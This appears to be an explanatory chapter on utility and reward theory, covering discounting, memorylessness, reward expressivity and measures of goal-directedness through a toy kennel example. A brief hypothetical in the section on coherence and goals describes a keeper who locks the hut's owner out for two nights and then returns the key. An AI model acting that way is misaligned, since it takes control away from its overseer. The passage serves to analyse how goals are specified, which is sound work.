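Pitis credits the economist Tjalling Koopmans with first deriving discounted additive utility from axioms, in 1960. Koopmans and his successors mostly considered streams of consumption or income whose amounts were known for certain. Pitis points out that they also assumed independence between periods, meaning that what happens at one time doesn't change the value of what happens at another. The textbook argument needs this independence as a further premise, because stationarity doesn't guarantee it. The dog's preferences violate this premise, because a second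 cold night is worse for it than a first.

Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found little support for the discounted sum as a description of human behaviour. Pitis doesn't think this counts against discounting as a standard of rational choice, since people often fall short of such standards. But he questions whether rational preferences require a fixed discount.

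### Why the dog's utilities are not a discounted sum

On the scale from the previous section, two warm nights are worth 0 to the dog, one cold night −1 and two cold nights −4. Suppose a builder tries to get these figures from a reward w for a warm night, a reward c for a cold night and a fixed discount factor γ. She needs:

(warm, warm): w + γw = 0

(warm, cold): w + γc = −1

(cold, warm): c + γw = −1

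(cold, cold): c + γc = −4

Adding the first and last equations gives w + c + γw + γc = −4. Adding the middle two gives the same expression on the left but −2 on the right, so no values of w, c and γ can satisfy both. Stretching the utility scale or moving its zero point doesn't help, because the two totals would still differ. Giving the second night its own pair of rewards doesn't help either, because each reward would still appear once in each total.

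The two kennels from the previous section show the same problem for lotteries. If the kennel that is warm on just one night is equally likely to be warm on the first or the second, each night is warm with probability 0.5 in either kennel. Any sum of nightly rewards then gives both kennels the same expected utility, but the dog's expected utility is −2 in the kennel with the unreliable heater and −1 in the other.

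The builder can miss this problem because a warm hut always stays warm, so (warm, cold) never happens and its equation can be dropped. Rewards of −1 for a cold first night and −3 for a cold second night then give every possible history the right utility. If the builder later adds a door that can blow open and let a warm hut go cold, (warm, cold) becomes possible, and these rewards would give it −3 instead of the correct −1.

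### Multiplying what follows

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, start from a weaker condition than additivity. They call preferences memoryless if the ranking of lotteries over what happens next depends only on the present state and not on how the agent got there. They prove that preferences satisfy this condition and the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if they have a utility function of this form:

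u(step, rest) = r(step) + m(step) × u(rest)

Each step has a reward r and a positive multiplier m, and a history with no steps has a utility of 0. The proof uses the fact from the previous section that two utility functions for the same ranking of lotteries differ only in scale and zero point. If preferences are memoryless, u(step, rest) and u(rest) represent the same ranking of what comes next, so u(step, rest) must equal u(rest) multiplied by a positive number m, plus a constant r.

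The dog's utilities fit this form. A cold night has a reward of −1 and a multiplier of 3, while a warm night has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1:

(warm, warm): 0 + 1 × 0 = 0

(warm, cold): 0 + 1 × (−1) = −1

(cold, warm): −1 + 3 × 0 = −1

(cold, cold): −1 + 3 × (−1) = −4

The keeper can still plan backwards, because multiplying by a positive number never changes which of two continuations is better. The second evening's values are the same as for the dog that minds every cold night equally. On the first evening, lighting the stove gives 0.1 × (−1 + 3 × (−0.7)) = −0.31, and waiting gives 0.7 × (−1 + 3 × (−0.1)) = −0.91. These match the expected utilities in the previous section.

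However, the multiplier also sets values the builder may never have considered. Three cold nights are worth −1 + 3 × (−4) = −13, four are worth −40, and thirty are worth about −103 trillion. A builder who chose 3 with a short stay in mind probably wouldn't accept these numbers.

Pitis had reached a similar formula from a different starting point. He ranks pairs of a starting state and a policy instead of histories, because a history may show that an agent took a risk and escaped harm, but not what the agent would have done otherwise. His main condition is dynamic consistency. If the keeper prefers one plan to another for the time after she lights the stove, she must still prefer that plan once the stove is lit and before she learns whether the night will be warm. The value of a policy is then a reward plus a factor times the expected value from the next state.

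The reward and the factor depend only on the present state and action, so they can't depend on whether the coming night turns out cold. To use the multiplier of 3, a builder would have to count each cold night one step later, when the next evening begins in a cold hut. She would also need a separate starting state, because the hut was already cold before the dog's first night.

To show that a fixed discount can fail, Pitis imagines an agent who walks forever along one of three paths on a cliff. The low path is worth 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50, and the agent can jump down but can't climb back up. If each path is a state and the discount factor is 0.9, the rewards that correctly value the best behaviour give −30 to staying on the high path and −20 to staying on the middle one. This wrongly ranks the middle path above the high one, and Pitis proves that no other discount factor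 below 1 solves the problem.

Even so, for any preferences that meet his axioms and have a best policy, there are ordinary rewards and a fixed discount that make the same policy best and give it the right value. They may still rank inferior policies in the wrong order. This may be good enough for a designer whose agent will find the best policy, but not for someone comparing two keepers who both act imperfectly.

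### Limiting the multiplier

Bowling and colleagues limit the multiplier to numbers between 0 and 1, so that it acts as a discount factor that can vary from step to step. They do this with an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. For any step and any lotteries A and B over what follows, these two mixtures must be equally good:

- the step followed by A, with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B alone otherwise
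- the step followed by B, with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A alone otherwise

When γ is 1, this means that if A and B are equally likely and one of them will come after an extra step, it doesn't matter which. To see what the axiom implies for utilities, we can set the expected utilities of the two mixtures equal and multiply both sides by 1 + γ:

u(step, A) + γu(B) = u(step, B) + γu(A)

u(step, A) − u(step, B) = γ(u(A) − u(B))

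Putting the same step before histories A and B therefore shrinks the difference between their utilities by the factor γ. If B has no steps, its utility is 0, and u(step, B) is the utility of the step alone. If we call this the step's reward, r(step), then u(step, A) = r(step) + γu(A).

For the dog, let the step be a cold night, let A be a warm night and let B be another cold night. The left side is −1 − (−4) = 3 and the right side is γ × (0 − (−1)) = γ. So γ would have to be 3, which the axiom doesn't allow. Bowling and colleagues prove that if γ could be larger than 1, their axiom would be equivalent to memorylessness.

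This result depends on comparing stays of different lengths, since it assumes that one warm night alone is worth 0 and one cold night alone is worth −1. If every stay lasts two nights, the builder doesn't need these comparisons and can instead give a warm night a reward of 3 and a multiplier of 1/3, and a cold night a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. The four histories then have utilities of 4, 3, 3 and 0. Each is 4 higher than before, so they represent the same preferences. With these rewards, a warm night makes later warmth less valuable, whereas before, a cold night made later cold worse.

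Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also describe two stronger conditions. Additivity sets every multiplier to 1, so a builder choosing the best continuation can ignore what has already happened, even when comparing lotteries in which that continuation occurs only some of the time. Path-obliviousness goes further and makes a history's utility depend only on where it starts and ends. This suits chess, where only the result counts, but not figure skating, where judges score the whole performance.

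| Condition added to the four axioms | Utility of a step followed by the rest | Does it fit the dog? |
|---|---|---|
| None | any number for each whole history | yes |
| Memorylessness | r + m × u(rest), with m above 0 | yes, with m = 3 after a cold night |
| Temporal γ-indifference | r + γ × u(rest), with γ from 0 to 1 for each step | only if all stays are equally long |
| Temporal γ-indifference with the same γ for every step | r + γ × u(rest) | no |
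| Additivity | r + u(rest) | no |
| Path-obliviousness | a number for the final state minus one for the starting state | no |

### Putting the past into the state

The builder can also keep a plain sum and change the state. As Bowling and colleagues point out, the four axioms alone are enough to write any utility as a sum of rewards, provided that each reward may depend on the whole history so far. The reward for a step is simply the amount by which it changes the utility:

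reward = u(history including the step) − u(history before the step)

For the dog, a first cold night has a reward of −1 and a second has −4 − (−1) = −3. To assign these rewards, the builder needs to know only whether there has been an earlier cold night, so she can add a yes-or-no marker for this to the state. The marker starts at "no" even though the hut was already cold, because cold before the dog's stay doesn't count. The four states become eight, but the one with a cold hut, no match and the marker at "no" can't occur. If the hut is cold and the match is gone, the keeper must have tried to light the stove and failed, so there has already been a cold night.

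The usual planning method now works without a multiplier. If the first night was cold, the second evening is worth −0.3 if the keeper still has her match and −2.1 if she doesn't. On the first evening, lighting the stove gives 0.1 × (−1 − 2.1) = −0.31 and waiting gives 0.7 × (−1 − 0.3) = −0.91, as before.

The marker and the multiplier give the same utility for two cold nights but not for three. With the marker, every cold night after the first adds −3, so three total −7 instead of the multiplier's −13. If the state leaves out the marker, these preferences are not memoryless. Suppose two nights remain, and the keeper can choose between one cold night for certain and an even chance of none or two. If the first night was warm, the certain cold night is better, with an expected utility of −1 compared with −2. If the first night was cold, both options add an expected −3. The first night's temperature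 changes how the remaining options rank, so no multiplier based on the night's temperature could reproduce these preferences.

For a small model, the marker is usually the better choice. A reader can see the penalty for each night, and the builder can decide how bad a third cold night is instead of accepting the value a multiplier implies.

How many states the model needs depends on how much of the past the preferences involve. A marker at most doubles the number. If every additional cold night has its own penalty, a thirty-night model needs a count of cold nights, which can make it up to 31 times as large. If it matters exactly which nights were cold, the state needs a full record of them, which grows as fast as the record of the keeper's actions did. For this reason, Abel, Dabney and colleagues doubt in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) that rewards based on the whole history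 are a reasonable target for a learning agent.

To add no more information about the history to the state than necessary, Pitis groups two histories together if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of all later plans, then treats each group as a state. This always makes the preferences memoryless. But there may be infinitely many groups even when the original model has only a few states, so the method doesn't guarantee a usable model.

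The agent also has to know what the larger state contains. Bowling and colleagues consider a designer who sees more than the agent and supplies each reward with the earlier discounts already applied. If a designer did this with the dog's multiplier, the keeper would receive −3 for a second cold night without keeping a record herself. But if she didn't know whether the first night had been cold, she couldn't predict the next reward, and in some models this would lead her to choose badly.

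### Goals that no reward can express

The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is the claim that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Abel and colleagues test the claim for a model whose states are already fixed. They allow a reward to depend on the present state, the action and the next state, but not on anything earlier. They consider three ways to specify a task:

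- a set of acceptable policies, which must all be equally good and better than every other policy
- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of histories of a fixed length, which may also have gaps

One counterexample works for all three. An agent passes through two states, has the same two actions in each, and should take each action once. Suppose the keeper has two dogs, Ash and Bramble, but room for only one in the hut each night. Over two nights, the keeper wants each dog to have one night inside. The good histories are (Ash, Bramble) and (Bramble, Ash), and the bad ones are (Ash, Ash) and (Bramble, Bramble).

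Each possible nightly reward appears once in the total for the good histories and once in the total for the bad ones, so the two totals are equal and the good histories can't both be better than the bad ones. The same argument ruled out a discounted sum for the dog. It also shows that if both good policies are optimal, both bad ones must be too. Abel and colleagues add that no discount factor or transition rule would change this.

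In another of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever one it picks. No reward that depends only on its position and action can make the four policies that do this better than all the others. In both cases, the right action in one state depends on what the agent does elsewhere. The builder can solve the keeper's problem by recording in the state which dog slept inside the night before, and giving a reward when the other dog sleeps inside.

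Abel and colleagues also describe a less troubling case, in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can make one policy better than the other, but both lead to the same lottery over histories. Anyone whose preferences are over histories therefore has no reason to want a reward that separates them.

When a suitable reward does exist, Abel and colleagues can find it with linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

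1. For each policy, calculate how often the agent can expect to take each action in each state, giving later visits less weight if there is a discount.
2. Write the policy's value as the sum of these figures, each multiplied by an unknown reward.
3. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require them to beat, by some margin, every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough to ensure that they beat all the others.
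5. Find the rewards that make the margin as large as possible. If the margin is above zero, these rewards express the task. Otherwise no reward does.

The time this takes grows only moderately with the size of the problem. But if the designer can choose reward values only from a limited list, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no fast general method is known.

To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each version of a small environment, usually one with four states and three actions. In nearly every version, some of the sets had no suitable reward. The share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. It rose when the acceptable policies only had to be better than the rest, rather than also exactly as good as each other. Because the goals were randomly generated, these results don't show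 how often people's actual goals would lack a suitable reward.

A ranking of histories also contains less information than a utility function. Without a discount, a reward of −1 for every cold night gives the dog's four histories 0, −1, −1 and −2, which is the right order. The dog's ranking would therefore pass the method's test for being expressible. But these rewards make the kennel with the unreliable heater just as good as the one that is certain to be warm on one night. A builder who has to compare risks should check the rewards against both lotteries and single histories.

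### Histories without an end

If the dog lives in the hut indefinitely, the rewards may add up to infinity. A discount factor γ below 1 prevents this. Russell and Song note that if every reward is between −R and R, the discounted total is between −R / (1 − γ) and R / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 for each cold night, an endless series of cold nights is worth −1 / 0.1 = −10.

The total can also be finite without a discount if the agent is certain to reach a state after which every reward is zero. A warm hut is such a state because it stays warm. If the hut is cold and the keeper has no match, the expected number of further cold nights in an endless stay is 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.3.

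If the multiplier is larger than 1, the expected utility of an endless stay may not be finite. The dog's multiplier is 3, and with no match the chance of another cold night is 0.7, so each extra night in the plan adds an expected loss 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 times that of the night before. The expected utility is −0.70 for one night, −2.17 for two and −5.26 for three, and it keeps falling without limit. If a cold hut stayed cold with probability 0.2, each night's expected loss would be 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 times that of the night before, and the expected utility of an endless stay would be −0.5.

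This explains why Pitis allows factors above 1 as long as the distant future matters less and less on average. The economists Meyer and Epstein had argued that the factor can never exceed 1, because repeating the same step forever would then lead to unlimited utilities. Pitis replies that some of these endless repetitions are impossible, like a chess game in which White plays the same opening move on every turn. An agent doesn't need to assign a utility to a history that no policy could bring about.

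When the totals don't converge, a builder can compare policies by their running totals. Bowling and colleagues count one policy as at least as good as another if, from some step onwards, its expected total is never lower. Under this rule, a policy with a higher average reward per step always ranks higher. The rule also ranks some policies with equal averages differently. A dog that is cold for a thousand nights and then warm forever has the same long-run average as a dog that is always warm, but its running total stays 1,000 lower.

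Some pairs remain unranked, however. Suppose one dog is cold on nights 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on, and another is cold on nights 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on. The dogs keep overtaking each other, so neither is ever permanently ahead. The ranking of endless histories can therefore have gaps even when the builder can rank every finite one.

A discount would settle this case in favour of the second dog, whose first cold night comes later, because it assumes that later nights matter less. With γ = 0.9, the hundredth night has about 0.00003 times the weight of the first, although the dog will be just as cold. Small changes in γ can also have large effects. Pitis notes that raising it from 0.990 to 0.991 increases the value of a constant endless reward by more than 10%. The right γ also depends on the length of a step, since 0.9 per night is the same as about 0.996 per hour.

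One reason to discount later rewards is that the stay might end. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh show that a discount factor has the same effect as a constant chance of stopping after each step. A factor of 0.9 is equivalent to a 10% chance each day that the dog's owner will take it home for good. A builder who discounts for this reason should put the 10% in the transition rule, where a reader can compare it with how often owners actually come. If the dog is certain to stay, she needs some other reason to discount its later nights.

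## Checking that the utility function rules something out

A builder who has a utility function can calculate which policy is best. She can also start with any policy, however strange, and find a utility function that makes it the best one. So unless she limits which functions she will accept, she can't predict anything about what an agent will do from knowing only that it maximises expected utility.

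### A utility function for every policy

The construction takes one line. For a deterministic policy π, which never chooses at random, let:

u(h) = 1 if every action in history h is the one π prescribes at that point, and 0 otherwise

An agent that follows π gets a utility of 1 whatever the weather does, and no policy can do better. Any policy that might depart from π has an expected utility below 1.

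Suppose a keeper never lights the stove in the hut. Of the nine possible histories, the three in which she waits on both evenings get utility 1 and the other six get 0.

| Policy | Expected utility, tailor-made function | Expected utility, dog |
|---|---|---|
| Never light | 1 | −2.17 |
| Wait, then light if still cold | 0.30 | −0.91 |
| Light at once | 0 | −0.31 |

The tailor-made function reverses the dog's ranking, but it satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, as any ranking by expected utility does.

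An observer who has seen only one history can do the same with even less information. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

A reward of 1 for each action that matches π works if all histories are equally long, but it can fail if actions affect a history's length. For example, if the keeper could extend the dog's stay by a week with one action that π forbids, she would lose one point and gain seven, so π would no longer be best. The function for whole histories avoids this problem because a single departure from π reduces the utility to 0.

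The construction derives the utility function from the policy, so we learn nothing new about the policy from the function. If a keeper waits on a cold first evening, one utility function consistent with that choice makes lighting the stove best on the second evening, and another makes waiting again best, so calling her a utility maximiser doesn't help us predict which she will do.

A utility function fixed beforehand still constrains the keeper's choices. If she adopts the dog's utility function, she has to light the stove at once, because waiting would not maximise it.

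The axioms also rule out some preferences, because they cover choices between all pairs of lotteries, including pairs the agent never faces. The keeper who preferred a gamble only when snow might block the road violated independence. We know this because we know both of her preferences, and we would have seen at most one of them during a single stay in the hut.

### Coherence and goals

The construction became important in a dispute about advanced AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety, had argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent, in that people won't be able to predict any violation of the axioms. Violations waste things the agent values, so strong optimisation should remove them. Rohin Shah replied in 2018 that this doesn't show such agents will have goals. Ronny Fernandez summarises the reply in *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*: all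 behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function doesn't imply having a goal. For example, if random numbers drive a robot's motors, some utility function gives 1 to exactly the twitches that result, but hardly anyone would say the robot was trying to achieve something.

Fernandez considers the argument sound but thinks it misses a connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disputes Shah's conclusion. She calls an agent goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Pressure toward such behaviour is plausible when people train or select agents by their results. If a trainer rewards keepers for warm huts, few keepers who wander in circles will remain. But this happens because of the reward the trainer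 chose, and the axioms alone wouldn't have excluded the wanderers.

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo examines what coherence could mean for behaviour over time. His example is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. She has wasted $150 if she cares only about which city she is in and could have stayed where she was. But if she cares about whole histories, she may prefer paying for the round trip to staying put.

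Ngo therefore considers limiting preferences to momentary states of the world, and finds two main problems. The limit excludes reasonable goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for a thousand years, because there may be no single state that contains enough information to show whether the author succeeded. The limit also fails to exclude the round trip, because the traveller comes back older and with memories of the journey, and so never returns to quite the same state.

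We normally ignore such differences. If somebody refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later, we call that inconsistent, even though she now remembers refusing. But the axioms allow an agent to care enormously about that memory. Ngo later lost confidence in his exact definitions of coherence, but not in the broad argument. He concludes that we should speak openly of goal-directedness, which is subjective, instead of looking for a formal property that coherent behaviour must have.

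Preferences about the distant future do tend to show in behaviour, because an agent that has them has reason to gather resources now, whatever it wants them for. We could predict that a keeper with plans for the end of winter will collect firewood, even without knowing what the plans are, but we couldn't predict this of a keeper who cares only about what she is doing at the moment.

An agent can have both kinds of preference, and some wishes can be expressed only with the second kind. Suppose the hut's owner wants to stay in charge of it throughout the dog's visit. A keeper who cares only about whether the owner is in charge at the end could lock him out for two nights and then return the key.

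### Restricting what utility may depend on

The most direct remedy is to state which features of a history may affect its utility. Suppose only the hut's final temperature counts. Then lighting the stove at once ties with waiting a night and lighting it if the hut is still cold, whatever numbers we give to warm and cold. The restriction therefore rules out a keeper who strictly prefers one of these policies.

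Watching her light the stove at once wouldn't reveal a strict preference, because an indifferent keeper might do the same. A small change to the hut gives a better test. Suppose the wood dries out during the first day, so that lighting the stove on the second evening works with probability 0.91 instead of 0.90. The probability of a warm hut at the end is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.91 = 0.937 if she waits, compared with 0.93 if she lights the stove at once. A keeper who wants only a warm hut at the end should therefore wait. If she knows about the wood and still lights the stove at once, she cares about something other than a warm hut at the end.

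The keeper has five deterministic policies. She can light the stove at once, or wait and then decide separately whether to light it if the hut is cold and whether to light it if the hut is warm. Different restrictions exclude different numbers of these policies.

| Restriction on utility | Policies that can be best |
|---|---|
| None | any of the five, without a tie |
| Only the final temperature counts | any of the five, but always in a tie |
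| Only the final temperature counts, and warm is better | three, always tied |
| Only the number of cold nights counts, and fewer is better | lighting the stove at once |

Requiring utility to depend only on the final temperature rules out many preferences but doesn't rule out any policy, since a keeper who never lights the stove may want the hut to be cold. To rule her out, the builder must also specify that a warm hut has higher utility than a cold one.

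The restriction has to specify which features count. "Only the final state counts" is too loose, because if the state includes a complete diary of the stay, any ranking of histories is allowed again. Broome limits the features another way, by counting outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Under his rule, the robot's twitches would be the same outcome as many other sequences of twitches that nobody has reason to tell apart, so no permitted function could single out the robot's sequence.

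### Goals against mechanisms

A builder can instead allow every utility function but prefer simple ones. The tailor-made function for a keeper who never lights the stove has to contain the rule "never light", so it is no simpler than the rule. Describing her goal is useful only if it explains her behaviour better than describing the behaviour itself does.

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a probability. A device description maps a system's past observations and actions directly to its next action. An agent description gives the system a goal and assumes that it usually takes the best action for that goal. Each type of description starts with probability 0.5, and Bayes' theorem updates the two probabilities as the system acts.

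In their experiment, a triangle moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle can be described as a device that reacts only to its last move and what is in front of it, or as an agent trying to reach one of the balloons. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a description gives to the triangle's path, so a lower score is better and a difference of 1 is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

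| Path | Device score | Agent score | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Following walls | 20.1 | 45.6 | device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
| Changing balloons on the way | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | device |

The triangle's straight path to a balloon was about 940 times as likely under the agent description. The method also allows for incompetent agents, as the 66-step path shows.

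However, the result depends on which goals the observer allows. The score of 30.3 is for agents that may switch goals. For agents that keep the same goal, it is 92.1, which would classify the triangle as a device. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, so the experiment doesn't show how well that goal would explain the path along the walls. The method offers no third option, so the random path got a 92% probability of being a device even though neither description predicted it well.

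The measure of simplicity matters as well. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving shorter descriptions a higher prior probability. If the prior also penalises devices for long computations but doesn't penalise agents for planning, almost everything may look like an agent. To correct for this, they propose penalising complicated goals more heavily. A thermostat remains a borderline case, because "heat when it is cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

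### Measuring how well a goal predicts

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a score. For a given utility function, they calculate it as follows:

1. For each expected utility the agent could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This assumes nothing about the agent except how well it does.
2. Choose the one of these policies that best predicts what the agent really does.
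3. Subtract the accuracy of guessing every action with equal probability, measuring accuracy by the average logarithm of the probability given to each action.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, the best prediction scores −0.50 and guessing scores −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. Stretching the utility scale or moving its zero point doesn't change the score. A constant utility function scores zero because it predicts random behaviour, so nobody can explain an agent's behaviour by saying that it is indifferent to everything.

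A high score doesn't mean that the agent serves the goal well. Suppose we score the keeper against the dog's utility function, and let her try to light the stove even without a match. If she lights it at once, only her first choice makes a difference, and she scores 0.69. If she never lights it, her second choice also makes a difference if the hut is still cold, which has probability 0.7, so she scores 1.7 × 0.69, or about 1.18. The keeper who is worst for the dog gets the higher score because she always does the worst thing for it and has more chances to do so. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving a negative score to policies that do worse than random would separate the two cases.

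They tested the measure in a small grid where an agent has to reach a corner without the wind blowing it over a cliff. As they made the agent's actions more random, its score fell towards zero. When they enlarged the target from one square to as many as four, the score of the best policy fell too, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. They also used a neural network to find the utility function that best explained the behaviour. The score under that function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest target squares, and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its path better than the true reward did.

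If the permitted utility functions can depend freely on the agent's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. To avoid repeating the triviality construction, the observer must therefore choose which variables the goal may concern. Even then, the measure can't always separate one goal from another. The keeper's actions affect the dog's comfort only through the temperature of the hut, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases an agent scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. So the measure can't show that the keeper cares about the dog and not just about a warm hut.

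*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) applies similar ideas to language models. It compares a model's performance on a task, such as building a tower from blocks, with what the model could achieve by fully using its abilities. Full use scores 1 and random performance scores 0. A keeper with shaky hands who always tries her best could score 1, even if she often fails to light the stove.

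*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) compares agents' moves through grids with the best possible moves. The share of optimal moves fell as the grids became larger and had more obstacles. Distance from the goal had a significant effect only in the larger grids. These results alone don't show whether the agents pursued the goal less consistently or just found the route harder to work out. The 2025 measure is meant to separate these two explanations.

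*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective. Measures of behaviour depend on assumptions about what goals and agents are, and attempts to find goals inside a system depend on how we interpret its internal states. The balloons and the choice of variables show this dependence. But two observers who agree on the permitted goals and the prior probabilities will calculate the same score, so others can check a score if the observer publishes these assumptions.

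### Checks on someone else's model

A reader can test whether a utility function rules anything out without calculating any of these scores:

1. Find out whether the builder chose the utility function before seeing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. If not, ask for a prediction about a new case, such as what the keeper would do with two matches.
2. Find a policy that the function makes worse than the best one, and see by how much. If every policy ties, the function gives no advice.
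3. Look for actions in the utility function. They may belong there, as when the owner wants the keeper to ask before using his stove. If the only reason for including an action is that the agent took it, the function is tailor-made.
4. Check whose beliefs the model uses. A keeper who thinks that lighting the stove rarely works may never light it and still be doing her best for the dog. If the builder can adjust both her beliefs and her utilities after the event, he can excuse anything she does.
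5. Change the transition rule and calculate the best policy again. Suppose damp wood reduces the chance that lighting the stove warms a cold hut from 0.9 to 0.2, which is less than the 0.3 from waiting. Under the dog's utility function, never lighting the stove becomes best, at −2.17 against −2.48 for lighting it at once. A function tailor-made for a keeper who lights the stove at once would still have her use the match.
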